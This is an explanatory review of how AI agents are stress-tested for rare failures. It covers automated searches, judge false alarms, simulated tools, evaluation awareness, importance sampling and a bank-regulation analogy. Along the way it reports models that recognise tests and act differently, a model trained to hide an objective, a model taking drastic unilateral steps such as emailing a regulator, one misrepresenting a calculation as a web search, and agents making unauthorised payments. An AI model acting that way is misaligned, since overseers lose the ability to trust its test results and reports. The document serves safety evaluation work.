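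CONTRA's comparisons show even less about the value of feedback. It found harmful behaviour in 80 of 100 skills, while an existing scanner flagged 38, but the scanner looks for malicious content in the skill files, which is a different problem. CONTRA also produced 38.2% of the target actions, compared with 7.8% for planted instructions. Nöther and colleagues infer that a badly configured agent is a much greater risk than one under attack. This does not follow, because CONTRA could keep revising its configurations, and a determined attacker could revise an attack too.

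By a rough calculation, random search could match CONTRA's success rate if each randomly written configuration had just a 0.4% chance of producing the target action. With 125 independent attempts per action, it would succeed for about 39% of the actions. Those successes would take about 12 rounds on average, compared with CONTRA's eight. CONTRA's lower average might mean that feedback helped, or only that some actions were much easier to produce than others.

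Searches may still save people a lot of time. Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, built a tester that reads an agent's code, interviews its developer and makes its tests harder or easier depending on the results. They compared it with ten professional annotators in tests of a travel planner and an agent that writes encyclopedia articles. The tester finished in 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators took ten days, including scheduling. The tester examined individual weaknesses more deeply but missed problems with tone that several annotators had noticed. The study concerned the quality of the agents' work rather than harm, and it did not compare adaptive search with random search.

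A fairly simple experiment could isolate the effect of feedback. For each of AutoElicit's seeds, a model could write ten rewordings without seeing any results, and the evaluator could run them all with the same realism check and judge. If the adaptive version still found more failures, the feedback would explain the difference. Feedback would probably matter most where failures are very rare, as they were for the simulated robots in the previous section.

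### How developers use automated audits

Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit on new Claude models before release, and has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model can write the tested model's instructions, simulate users and tools, and rewind a conversation dozens of times. A judge then scores the tested model on about 30 kinds of behaviour.

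Anthropic uses the scores to compare successive models. It reported that Claude Opus 5 was its best-scoring model at release. The later Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour, according to its system card. People write the starting scenarios and the investigator adapts within them, so the audit combines a fixed list of scenarios with a search. It does not start from one harm and look for the most plausible route to it. The system card for Mythos Preview also lists tests, separate from the audit, for destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal.

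Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest model to go through the audit, also underlies the publicly available Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In 43% of the audit's records, evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 suggested that it had recognised a test and let this affect a choice (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

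The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the tool independent of any AI developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An audit that begins with 1,150 handwritten scenarios could miss such a context if none of them comes close to it, however well the investigator adapts.

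## When is a failure found by search a real one?

A failure is real if the agent did something harmful, under conditions that could plausibly occur, when it could have acted safely. A search can report failures that meet none of these requirements, because it keeps whatever the judge counts as a failure. Dharna and colleagues describe AI systems that met an objective as written but missed its purpose. A search for failures can do the same, exploiting an unreliable judge or an unrealistic tool as readily as a weakness in the agent.

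### How a search magnifies a judge's mistakes

Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 1.5% of safe runs as failures. In a fixed-scenario test with 100 safe runs, this would produce one or two false alarms. Now suppose that a search tries 125 conditions and the agent behaves safely in all of them. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.985^125 ≈ 85%.

An evaluator might run 100 such searches, each for a different harmful action. If the agent really takes the action in only ten of them, about 76 of the other 90 will produce a false alarm. The evaluator would report about 86 failures, of which at most ten are real, even though the judge is right about more than 98% of runs.

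A search that uses the judge's scores to choose its next condition can do even worse, because the judge's errors are then no longer independent. Suppose the judge mistakes a payment form that the refund agent filled in but never sent for an actual payment. The search would then increasingly choose conditions that lead the agent to fill in forms without sending them.

One remedy is a stricter judge. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a method for keeping an automatic judge's false alarms below a chosen rate. But keeping the chance of any false alarm in 125 runs below 5% requires a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one safe run in 2,400. To be 95% confident of such a low rate, the evaluator would have to test the judge on about 7,300 safe runs and find no false alarms. Having people check the runs that the judge flags takes much less work.

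The evaluator should then report the share of flagged runs that people confirmed. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because the number of false alarms also depends on how many runs the search tried and how often the agent really failed. If the agent never fails, even a good judge's flags will all be false. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The judge flagged a small share of the runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. In most of them, the model had a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice.

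CONTRA, the search through an assistant's settings, did much better on this measure. Nöther and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers on 100 runs it had flagged and 100 it had not. The judge was 98.5% accurate, or wrong on three of the 200 runs, so the reviewers confirmed at least 97 of the 100 it had flagged. If those runs are typical, correcting for false alarms would lower CONTRA's success rate from 39.2% to about 38% at worst.

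The human check was essential because a false-alarm rate of just 0.4% per run could have produced every success that CONTRA reported. The 98.5% figure does not imply that the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of safe runs, since at that rate about 85% of CONTRA's searches would have reported a failure.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rate depends on the runs it reads, so an evaluator who has checked a judge on one agent can't assume it will be as accurate on another. The paper recommends that people audit a random sample of runs for each agent. When few runs are flagged, people can read them all. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), people read all 131 runs in which customer-service agents had completed the task but apparently broken the rules, and confirmed 92% to 95% of the judge's findings.

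The judge also needs the right evidence. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in 416 records of agents working with patient files and asked six language models to find them. When the judges saw only the final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance. Together, the judges and a rule-based program that could read the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors. For the refund agent, a short program can compare the payment log with the approval log, and people can examine the cases that no rule covers.

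### Simulated tools and users

Most searches use simulated tools, because a test should not delete real messages or pay out real money. CONTRA's tools were small programs or language models that imitated the real tools' output. Nöther and colleagues acknowledge that simulation may miss some details of a real deployment. A simulated approval service might return an error that the real one never returns, and the shop would then learn very little from the agent's response to it.

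Simulated users can distort a run too. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it could not verify a booking, and the model playing the customer confirmed made-up reservation details, which the rest of the run relied on. Real customers also say false things, so this isn't automatically a flaw, but the evaluator should decide in advance whether the simulated customer may do so.

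Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic simulated tools are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using records of OpenAI employees' sessions with the coding agent Codex. They showed a model two endings of the same session, one with real tool results and one with simulated results, and asked it to pick the real one. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no special help. The rate was 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could use the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

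A simulated result can still look real and be wrong. In a separate experiment with ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. Their largest error was for a behavior in which the model used the browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. It was 21 times as common as they had predicted. They trace most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one. An evaluator who finds a failure with simulated tools should therefore repeat the test with the real software, running on a copy of the data with payments switched off.

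### Conditions that suggest the harm

A search may also succeed by finding an instruction that is nearly a request for the harm. One of CONTRA's targets for a weather skill was to fill the user's disk with files. The successful configuration told the assistant to save a new weather image in the disk's root directory on every scheduled run. This instruction didn't mention filling the disk, but following it for long enough would do so. An assistant with better judgement might have asked when to delete the old images, but this one was doing what it was told.

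The search's own instructions can produce failures that aren't real. Souly and colleagues had told the model running their tests to find misalignment. Given a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics, it sometimes changed the task to teaching the model to solve pupils' homework instead of helping them learn, which the tested models sometimes refused to do. The researchers removed the instruction for their ordinary research tasks. An evaluator can't remove it when the search is meant to find harm, but can have people read each condition without knowing how the agent responded. If they think the condition requests or authorises the harmful act, the failure doesn't count.

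Another check is to replace the part of the input suspected of causing the failure with something neutral. *Why Did My Model Do That?* studied Kimi K2.5, which reported apparent wrongdoing in 65% of runs after reading a legal file about surveillance. When the file contained mundane text instead, the model made no such reports, which confirmed that the surveillance material caused the behaviour. If a search found that an agent issued unauthorised refunds after "don't bother the staff" was added to its policy file, replacing that phrase with neutral text would show whether the failure depends on it.

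A scenario can pass the solvability check because it leaves a safe option open, yet still remove the one that people would normally use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, examined why GPT-5.5 took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, during audits with Petri, the automated tester described in the previous section. It did so when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody it could reach. In more realistic audits, with a person available, it raised the matter through ordinary channels. The drastic behaviour may still matter, but only for deployments where the agent can't reach anyone.

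### Failures that vanish on a second run

A failure found by search can be genuine even if the reported condition didn't cause it. Suppose the refund agent makes an unauthorised payment in 2% of runs, whatever the customer writes. A search that tries 125 wordings of the customer's email, once each, has a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. It would report the wording used in the failed run, but repeat runs with that wording would fail only about 2% of the time, as they would with any other wording.

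Repeated runs under the condition that the search found show how often the agent fails there. The evaluator must leave the original failed run out of this estimate, because the search selected the condition on the basis of that failure and including it would bias the estimate upwards. As with a fixed test suite, the evaluator also needs runs under the ordinary condition. If the agent fails about as often there, the fault is in its everyday behaviour, which is more serious than a sensitivity to one odd email.

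CONTRA stops at the first success, so some of the configurations it finds may cause the action nearly every time and others only rarely. A failure that doesn't recur in 20 repeats could still occur in up to about 14% of runs, so a few repeats without a failure don't prove it was a fluke. For an irreversible action such as deleting a company's database, even one confirmed case in 100 runs may justify a repair.

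### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Researchers measure evaluation awareness by looking for suspicion that the model expresses unprompted, or by asking it directly whether a conversation was a test.

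When asked, models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test records and 333 records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

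Models are much less likely to say that they suspect a test. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without its reasoning mode and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control a robot, found suspicion in 19% of hazardous tasks in which the model responded once, but only 6% of those in which it acted and observed repeatedly.

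A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly distinguish tests from real prompts by looking at the internal activity of six open-weight models. Yet each model showed signs of suspicion, even weak ones, in at most 6.1% of its answers, and the internal activity barely predicted which answers those were. Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model had so often said that it was in a test.

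Models recognise contrived tests more easily, mainly because of what the tests ask them to do. Souly and colleagues imitated the coding tool Claude Code so closely that, on ordinary coding tasks, the best model could identify the test only 62% of the time when choosing between a test and a real session. On the sabotage tasks, models still found the tests easy to recognise, often because the stakes were so high. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the scenario. A test that asks the refund agent to handle a €350 refund while the approval service is down should therefore be harder to recognise than one involving a secret plan to replace the agent, because the refund is an ordinary task.

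A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more safely, which can hide failures from the search. In *SayDo*, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other runs. This comparison alone can't show that suspicion made the model careful, since the most dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. Experiments that change a model's internal activity provide stronger evidence. An Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one internal signal of evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* also cites work by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute showing that expressed awareness inflates safety scores.

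A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also create failures. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests that the model's view of the test's purpose matters. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety. In one *SayDo* run, a model considered that refusing might be the correct answer, guessed that the test probably called for pouring a liquid, and poured it.

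These two effects do not cancel out in a search. The search discards a condition if suspicion makes the agent careful, and so misses the failure, but it keeps and reports the condition if suspicion makes the agent careless. Ahlqvist and colleagues found a related problem when they gave Petri more attempts per audit and kept the most concerning one. The selected attempts showed worse behaviour than audits designed for realism, but were also much less realistic.

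Using real usage data is the best available way to make tests harder for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Across three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For the refund agent, an evaluator could start from a real email thread and real order records, then make only the changes the search needs. Each change might reveal that the situation is a test, so the evaluator should check whether the model can tell the altered records from the originals.

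Making a test more realistic can make the agent look better or worse. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each of Petri's moves and choose the version that looked most like real use. Concerning behaviour rose in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell in GPT-5.5. Part of the reason is that the realistic audits were subtler. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse requests that were openly harmful but went along with harm inside routine work. The realistic audits were still recognisable as tests. When Sonnet 4.6 compared one with a real conversation, it judged the audit more realistic only 26% of the time, up from 10% before the changes.

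### Could a clever search make any agent look bad?

A sceptic could accept all these checks and still object that every complicated system fails somewhere. A clever search will find a failure if it has enough attempts, so its success reflects the quality of the search rather than the safety of the agent. This is a strong objection to a report that gives only a count, such as "we found 50 failures". It also applies to comparisons between agents tested with different numbers of attempts, such as 1,000 for one and 100 for the other.

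A reverse stress test is supposed to show that the agent fails under a *plausible* condition, and the objection is much weaker against that claim. If customers do send urgent emails during outages, it doesn't matter that a program generated the test. Searches also don't always succeed; CONTRA found nothing for most of its target actions.

The reply depends on defining "plausible" before the search starts. Otherwise, once a search has found a dramatic failure, the evaluator will be tempted to judge the strange email that triggered it realistic, and the developer to judge it unrealistic. The evaluator should write down beforehand the condition space, the test of realism, the failure criterion, the number of attempts and the number of repeats. Williams and colleagues similarly fixed their predictions and measurement procedures before examining the GPT-5.4 results used to check them.

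Fixed rules will sometimes exclude a condition that turns out to be realistic. For example, the rules might allow outages of up to an hour, but the search tool accidentally simulates a six-hour outage, and the shop's staff then remember that this happened last winter. The evaluator can report the result separately as a lead and include longer outages in the next search. Adding it to the original count would let the evaluator decide what counts after seeing the results, which the rules were meant to prevent.

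### A checklist for accepting a failure

Suppose the search returns a case in which the agent makes an unauthorised €350 payment when the approval service is down, the policy note is ambiguous and the customer is in a hurry. The evaluator should do five things before accepting this as a real failure.

1. Run the condition another 20 times and the ordinary condition 20 times, leaving out the run that the search found. Report both failure counts, and add more runs if the harm would be severe but the failure seems rare.
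2. Have a person compare the payment and approval logs for the runs that the judge flagged. Have someone else, who doesn't know the results, decide whether the condition meets the realism rules and whether its wording authorises the payment.
3. Show that a safe alternative exists that needs only the information and tools the refund agent had.
4. Replace each unusual element with an ordinary one and repeat the runs. If the agent fails as often with a patient customer, the urgency is unnecessary and the shop has a more common problem than the search suggested. Changes that matter only in combination should stay together.
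5. Repeat the simplified condition in a copy of the shop's real system, with real records and payments switched off. If the failure disappears, compare the tool responses and look for signs that the agent suspected a test in either setting. The simulation may have caused the failure, or the new setting may be hiding it.

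## What does a test result say about the failure rate in use?

An evaluator who has confirmed a failure still doesn't know whether it will happen every day or once in ten years. A fixed-scenario test can put an upper limit on the failure rate if its runs are a fair sample of real use. A search can't do this alone because it deliberately selects dangerous conditions. Its findings can contribute to an estimate of the failure rate if the evaluator knows how often those conditions occur in use.

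### The upper limit from a clean test

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent runs, sampled at random from real use, without a safety failure. If its failure rate is *R*, the chance of this result is (1 − *R*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *R* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*, since e^−3 is about 0.05. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, so the agent could still fail 300 times in a million runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

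Uesato and colleagues use a self-driving car to illustrate how much testing may be needed. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, the manufacturer has to test the car for at least 100 million miles before it can justify selling the car. For 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need 300 million miles without an accident.

A test that finds no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, but it does not show that the rate is zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found none of the misbehaviour it tested for in 2,800 runs. The upper limit from that result is about 1,070 failures per million runs, and it applies only to the scenarios in that evaluation.

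The limit applies to use only if the tested conditions represent use. In the invented example from the first section, the refund agent never fails on an ordinary request. If the evaluator ran a million ordinary requests, the formula would give a limit of 3 failures in a million. In use, the agent fails 800 times in a million requests, always while the approval service is down. Testing more ordinary requests would lower the calculated limit without changing the real failure rate.

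Repeats can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 real emails, each run 100 times. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the email, the evaluator has only about 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3%.

### From a dangerous condition to a rate

CONTRA, the search through an assistant's settings, produced the harmful action for 39.2% of its targets. That figure is the search's success rate, and it does not depend on how many people use such settings.

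To get a rate, the evaluator has to multiply by the frequency of the condition. If the refund agent meets a condition in 0.1% of real runs and fails in 20% of those, the condition contributes

0.001 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200 failures per million runs.

The 20% is an estimate. If it comes from 10 failures in 50 fresh runs, the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 34%, so the contribution is roughly 100 to 340 per million, before accounting for uncertainty in the 0.1%. Contributions from several conditions can be added only if the conditions don't overlap. An evaluator who counts "outage" and "outage with an urgent customer" separately will count some failures twice.

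The probability of a single failure path cannot replace this calculation. Adaptive stress testing returns the most likely path to a failure along with its probability, which Lipkis and Agogino warn is easily misread as a sign of exceptionally low risk. A path specifies every detail, such as an outage that starts at 14:07 and lasts 41 minutes. That exact outage may have a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but the agent would fail just as badly if the outage lasted 40 or 42 minutes, and the failure rate includes all of these paths.

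### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the general method for turning deliberately dangerous tests into a failure rate. The evaluator tests condition *c* with probability *q*(*c*) instead of its real probability *p*(*c*), and corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. With *n* runs,

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum of *p*(*c*)/*q*(*c*) over the runs that failed.

If a condition occurs 500 times as often in the test as in real use, it gets a weight of 1/500. For the refund agent, the evaluator might split 1,000 runs equally between the two dangerous conditions. The table shows the expected result.

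| Condition | Real share, *p*(*c*) | Test share, *q*(*c*) | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval service down | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Service down and ambiguous note together | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 300 | 0.6 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.8, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.08%. A random sample of real requests would need about 93,000 runs to be equally precise.

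Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when *q*(*c*) is proportional to *p*(*c*) × √*f*(*c*), where *f*(*c*) is the chance of failure under *c*. Here that would put 72% of the runs under the outage alone, which is slightly better than an even split. The agent rarely fails under that condition, but each failure there carries a lot of weight in the estimate. A poor guess at *f*(*c*) makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the test includes every condition in which the agent can fail.

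The estimate depends on *p*(*c*). If the evaluator guesses that the combination occurs in 1% of requests instead of 0.1%, the estimate rises from 0.08% to 0.62%. More runs won't correct a wrong guess, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for one, because it covers only the randomness of the runs.

A failure region that the search never found causes an error that is harder to notice. If the evaluator never tests the combination, the estimate settles at 0.02%, a quarter of the true rate, and the interval narrows around that wrong value. Including the combination in very few runs hardly helps. If it makes up one test run in 10,000, a failure there has a weight of 10. About 94% of tests with 1,000 runs will contain no such failure and will give an estimate near 0.02%. The rest will give an estimate above 1%. The average over many tests is correct, but an evaluator who runs one test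 will probably get an estimate that is much too low.

Reichherzer and colleagues saw both errors when they applied importance sampling to a model that writes code. They sampled from an altered version of the model in which security mistakes were common, then weighted the results. On one task, the altered version never made the mistakes in the form the original did, so the estimate was about 77 times too low and its 95% interval excluded the true rate. On another task, a single heavily weighted failure could dominate the result, and the estimate was 11 times too high.

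Standard diagnostics may not reveal the problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the weights in a sample can look reassuringly uniform even when the sample has missed an important kind of failure. Lipkis and Agogino therefore suggest using plain random sampling to set a separate upper limit on the failure rate, even if that sampling produces no failures. Suppose the known dangerous conditions contribute 200 failures per million runs, and 30,000 random runs outside those conditions produce none. Failures outside the known conditions then contribute at most about 100 per million, so the total is probably between 200 and 300 per million.

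### Why the worst condition looks worse than it is

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 wordings of a customer's email, ten times each, and the agent's true chance of failure is 10% for every one of them. There is a 72% chance that at least one wording will fail four or more times. The evaluator would then report a failure rate of 40% or more for a wording that did worse than the others only by bad luck. This exaggeration grows when a search compares more conditions or gives each one fewer runs. The fresh runs that the evaluator needs anyway to confirm a failure would bring the figure back to about 10%.

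Differences between wordings can still be real. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would help was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The 19% may be somewhat too high because it is the highest of 25 estimates, but this can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Harmful answers also appeared sooner when Angell and colleagues took new samples with the wordings that had looked most dangerous. One wording therefore doesn't represent a type of request well, and an evaluator who wants a failure rate has to sample wordings as customers write them.

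### Estimating rare failures under one condition

A model may fail so rarely under a given condition that a few repeated tests show no failures. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model helped with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts per request. Three recent methods estimate such small probabilities by changing the model instead of the condition.

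Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight the answers by their probability under the original model. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model, then draw fresh samples from it. They tested this on two small models with events as rare as one in a billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen word in a short text. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true rate.

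Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training to measure how the training changed the probability of each next word. They then reverse that change, continuing past the original model until failures are common. The logarithm of the failure rate often follows a nearly straight line along this path, so they measure its value and slope where failures are common and extend the line back to the safety-trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs per measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct counting. On the task where the importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low, their estimate was off by 31%. The method can still fail if the logarithm of the failure rate curves along the path, and two estimates were off by factors of five and eight.

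All three methods need access to the model's word probabilities or its internal workings, which a company renting a model usually lacks. The experiments also used short, single answers, whereas an agent's run is much longer and the weights multiply at every step. If the altered model makes each of 50 steps 1.2 times as likely as the original does, the run becomes about 9,000 times as likely. Small differences between runs therefore produce very different weights. For now, an evaluator of the refund agent would do better to reweight the conditions than to reweight the agent's outputs.

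### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025; not the AutoElicit team) forecast how dangerous the worst input in a large deployment will be. They estimate the probability *P* that each test input produces the bad behaviour, even when *P* is tiny, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *P*). They then plot the logarithm of the share of inputs above each score, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to higher scores.

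So −ln *P* for the worst input shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of inputs grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves each time.

| Number of inputs | −ln *P* for the worst input | *P* for the worst input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |

A test of 1,000 inputs might well contain no failure at all, yet the pattern points to serious trouble at 100,000.

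When Jones and colleagues used 900 inputs to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes tested, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. The researchers also varied the instructions given to an ordinary assistant and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, though an agent with real tools may not act as its answers suggest.

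The forecast assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how a rare kind of input can make the forecast wrong. If one input in a hundred million is especially dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common inputs. Similarly, a thousand refund requests from days when the approval service worked would reveal little about how the agent behaves during an outage.

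This happens with real data too. Schwarzer and Niekum took user-written prompts labeled toxic in a dataset and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the model itself to make its worst cases easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments, but it needs safeguards. In one run without them, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

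Angell and colleagues report good forecasts for unseen requests using their more direct estimates of harm. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so for most of the unseen requests, the test set contained other rewordings of the same request. Forecasting for a new type of request would be a much harder test.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

If a search finds nothing, either the agent has no such fault or the search missed it. How far the result should reassure anyone depends on the search's power, the chance that it would have found a fault if one existed. Write *s* for this power and *b* for the probability, before the search, that the agent has a fault. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a fault remains is

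*b*(1 − *s*) / (*b*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *b*).

If the probability of a fault is 50% before a search, finding nothing lowers it to 9% when the search has a power of 90%, but only to 44% when the power is 20%, however many hours the search ran.

An evaluator can measure a search's power by planting faults. For the refund agent, a colleague could prepare 20 altered copies, each with an instruction to skip approval under some combination of conditions, and hand them over without revealing the combinations. If the search finds 18 of the 20 faults, its measured power is 90%. But with only 20 faults, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the search misses at most about 28% of faults like these. The planted faults should also resemble natural ones. Some should cause failures only occasionally, because a weakness that shows in one run out of fifty is harder to find than an instruction that makes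 the agent fail every time. An old version of the agent with a fault that the developer has since repaired is also a good test.

Planting a known fault in a model can show what a search needs in order to find it. Shah and colleagues describe an audit in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, and other teams tried to discover the objective. Several succeeded, mainly because they had samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. A clean result therefore deserves less confidence when the searcher had less access, whether the search is automated or done by people, as it was here.

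Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that stress tests are better at showing that a system is vulnerable than at guaranteeing that it is safe, because an attack method unknown to the testers might have exposed a failure. They suggest compensating by giving testers advantages that a real attacker would lack, and accept that a well-resourced team finding nothing is some evidence of safety.

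Withstanding some attacks in a test doesn't show that a system will withstand others. In 2018, several papers at a machine learning conference presented defences for image classifiers, and each defence had withstood the attacks its inventors tried. Seven of these defences relied on obscuring the classifier's gradients, which an attacker can use to work out how to change an image to fool it. Within months, other researchers had completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

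But the attackers studied these defences and designed new attacks against them. A server outage doesn't adapt to the refund agent, and customers who write ambiguous emails aren't looking for its weak points. So a search's record of finding most planted faults is better evidence that the agent is safe under benign conditions than that it is safe against attackers. If the claim is only that failures are rare, random sampling can support it by putting a definite upper limit on the failure rate, which no search for a counterexample can do. The asymmetry is strongest for the claim that the agent will never fail. No number of safe runs can prove this, since an agent that behaves randomly might still fail on the next one.

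## Which parts of bank stress testing carry over to AI agents?

Even with an accurate failure rate, a company still has to decide what to do about its agent. Bank supervisors' standard remedy is to make the bank hold more capital. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this remedy would not work for agents, although much of the way banks manage risky models would. Their monograph is preliminary and theoretical, and its numbers are only illustrative, so it has no data to support its arguments. Its views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

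| Bank practice | Equivalent for agents | Does it carry over, according to Nagaraj and Lee? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models, with closer checks on the riskier ones | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reach and whether their actions can be undone | Yes |
| Independent experts challenge the model | Independent testers try to make the agent fail | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Reverse stress test | Reverse stress test | Yes, and it matters more |
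| Spreading risk over many borrowers | Running many agents | No, if the agents share a model |
| Capital | Safeguards that limit the harm | No |

They think the analogy fails in three ways. AI agents take actions, while bank models only produce estimates. The main source of stress on an agent may be an adversary who adapts, and agents have no equivalent of a bank's capital.

### Can anyone list the dangerous conditions?

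Nagaraj and Lee think reverse stress testing matters more for agents because nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, but they are only partly right about the scenarios. Many of the incidents that OpenAI has disclosed began in ordinary situations that an evaluator could easily list. Combinations of conditions are much harder to list, and most of the harmful actions that Nöther and colleagues found involved at least two changed settings files.

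Banks have the same difficulty. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, for example, the guess about interest rates was wrong. A better reason to expect more from the method when it is applied to agents is that an evaluator can test the real agent instead of a model of it.

The argument is also incomplete, because the method still requires somebody to list the bad outcomes. This is easy for the refund agent, but few testers would have thought to list an agent paying for something with a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it. A broader failure criterion, such as "uses anything it had no permission to use", would cover this case, but a judge will make more mistakes applying it than applying a payment limit.

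### Actions instead of estimates

A bank's credit model produces a number, such as a borrower's chance of default, and people usually have time to question it before the bank loses money. An agent's output can be the payment itself. Nagaraj and Lee therefore adapt the formula for loan losses to measure consequences:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach.

Reach is how many accounts, records or euros the action can affect. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, a run of *T* steps contains at least one harmful action with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. At 0.1% per step, that probability is 1.0% for 10 steps and 4.9% for 50. Severity falls if someone can notice the harm in time and repair it. For example, if the shop notices 80% of unauthorised payments in time and recovers half of those, severity falls by 40%.

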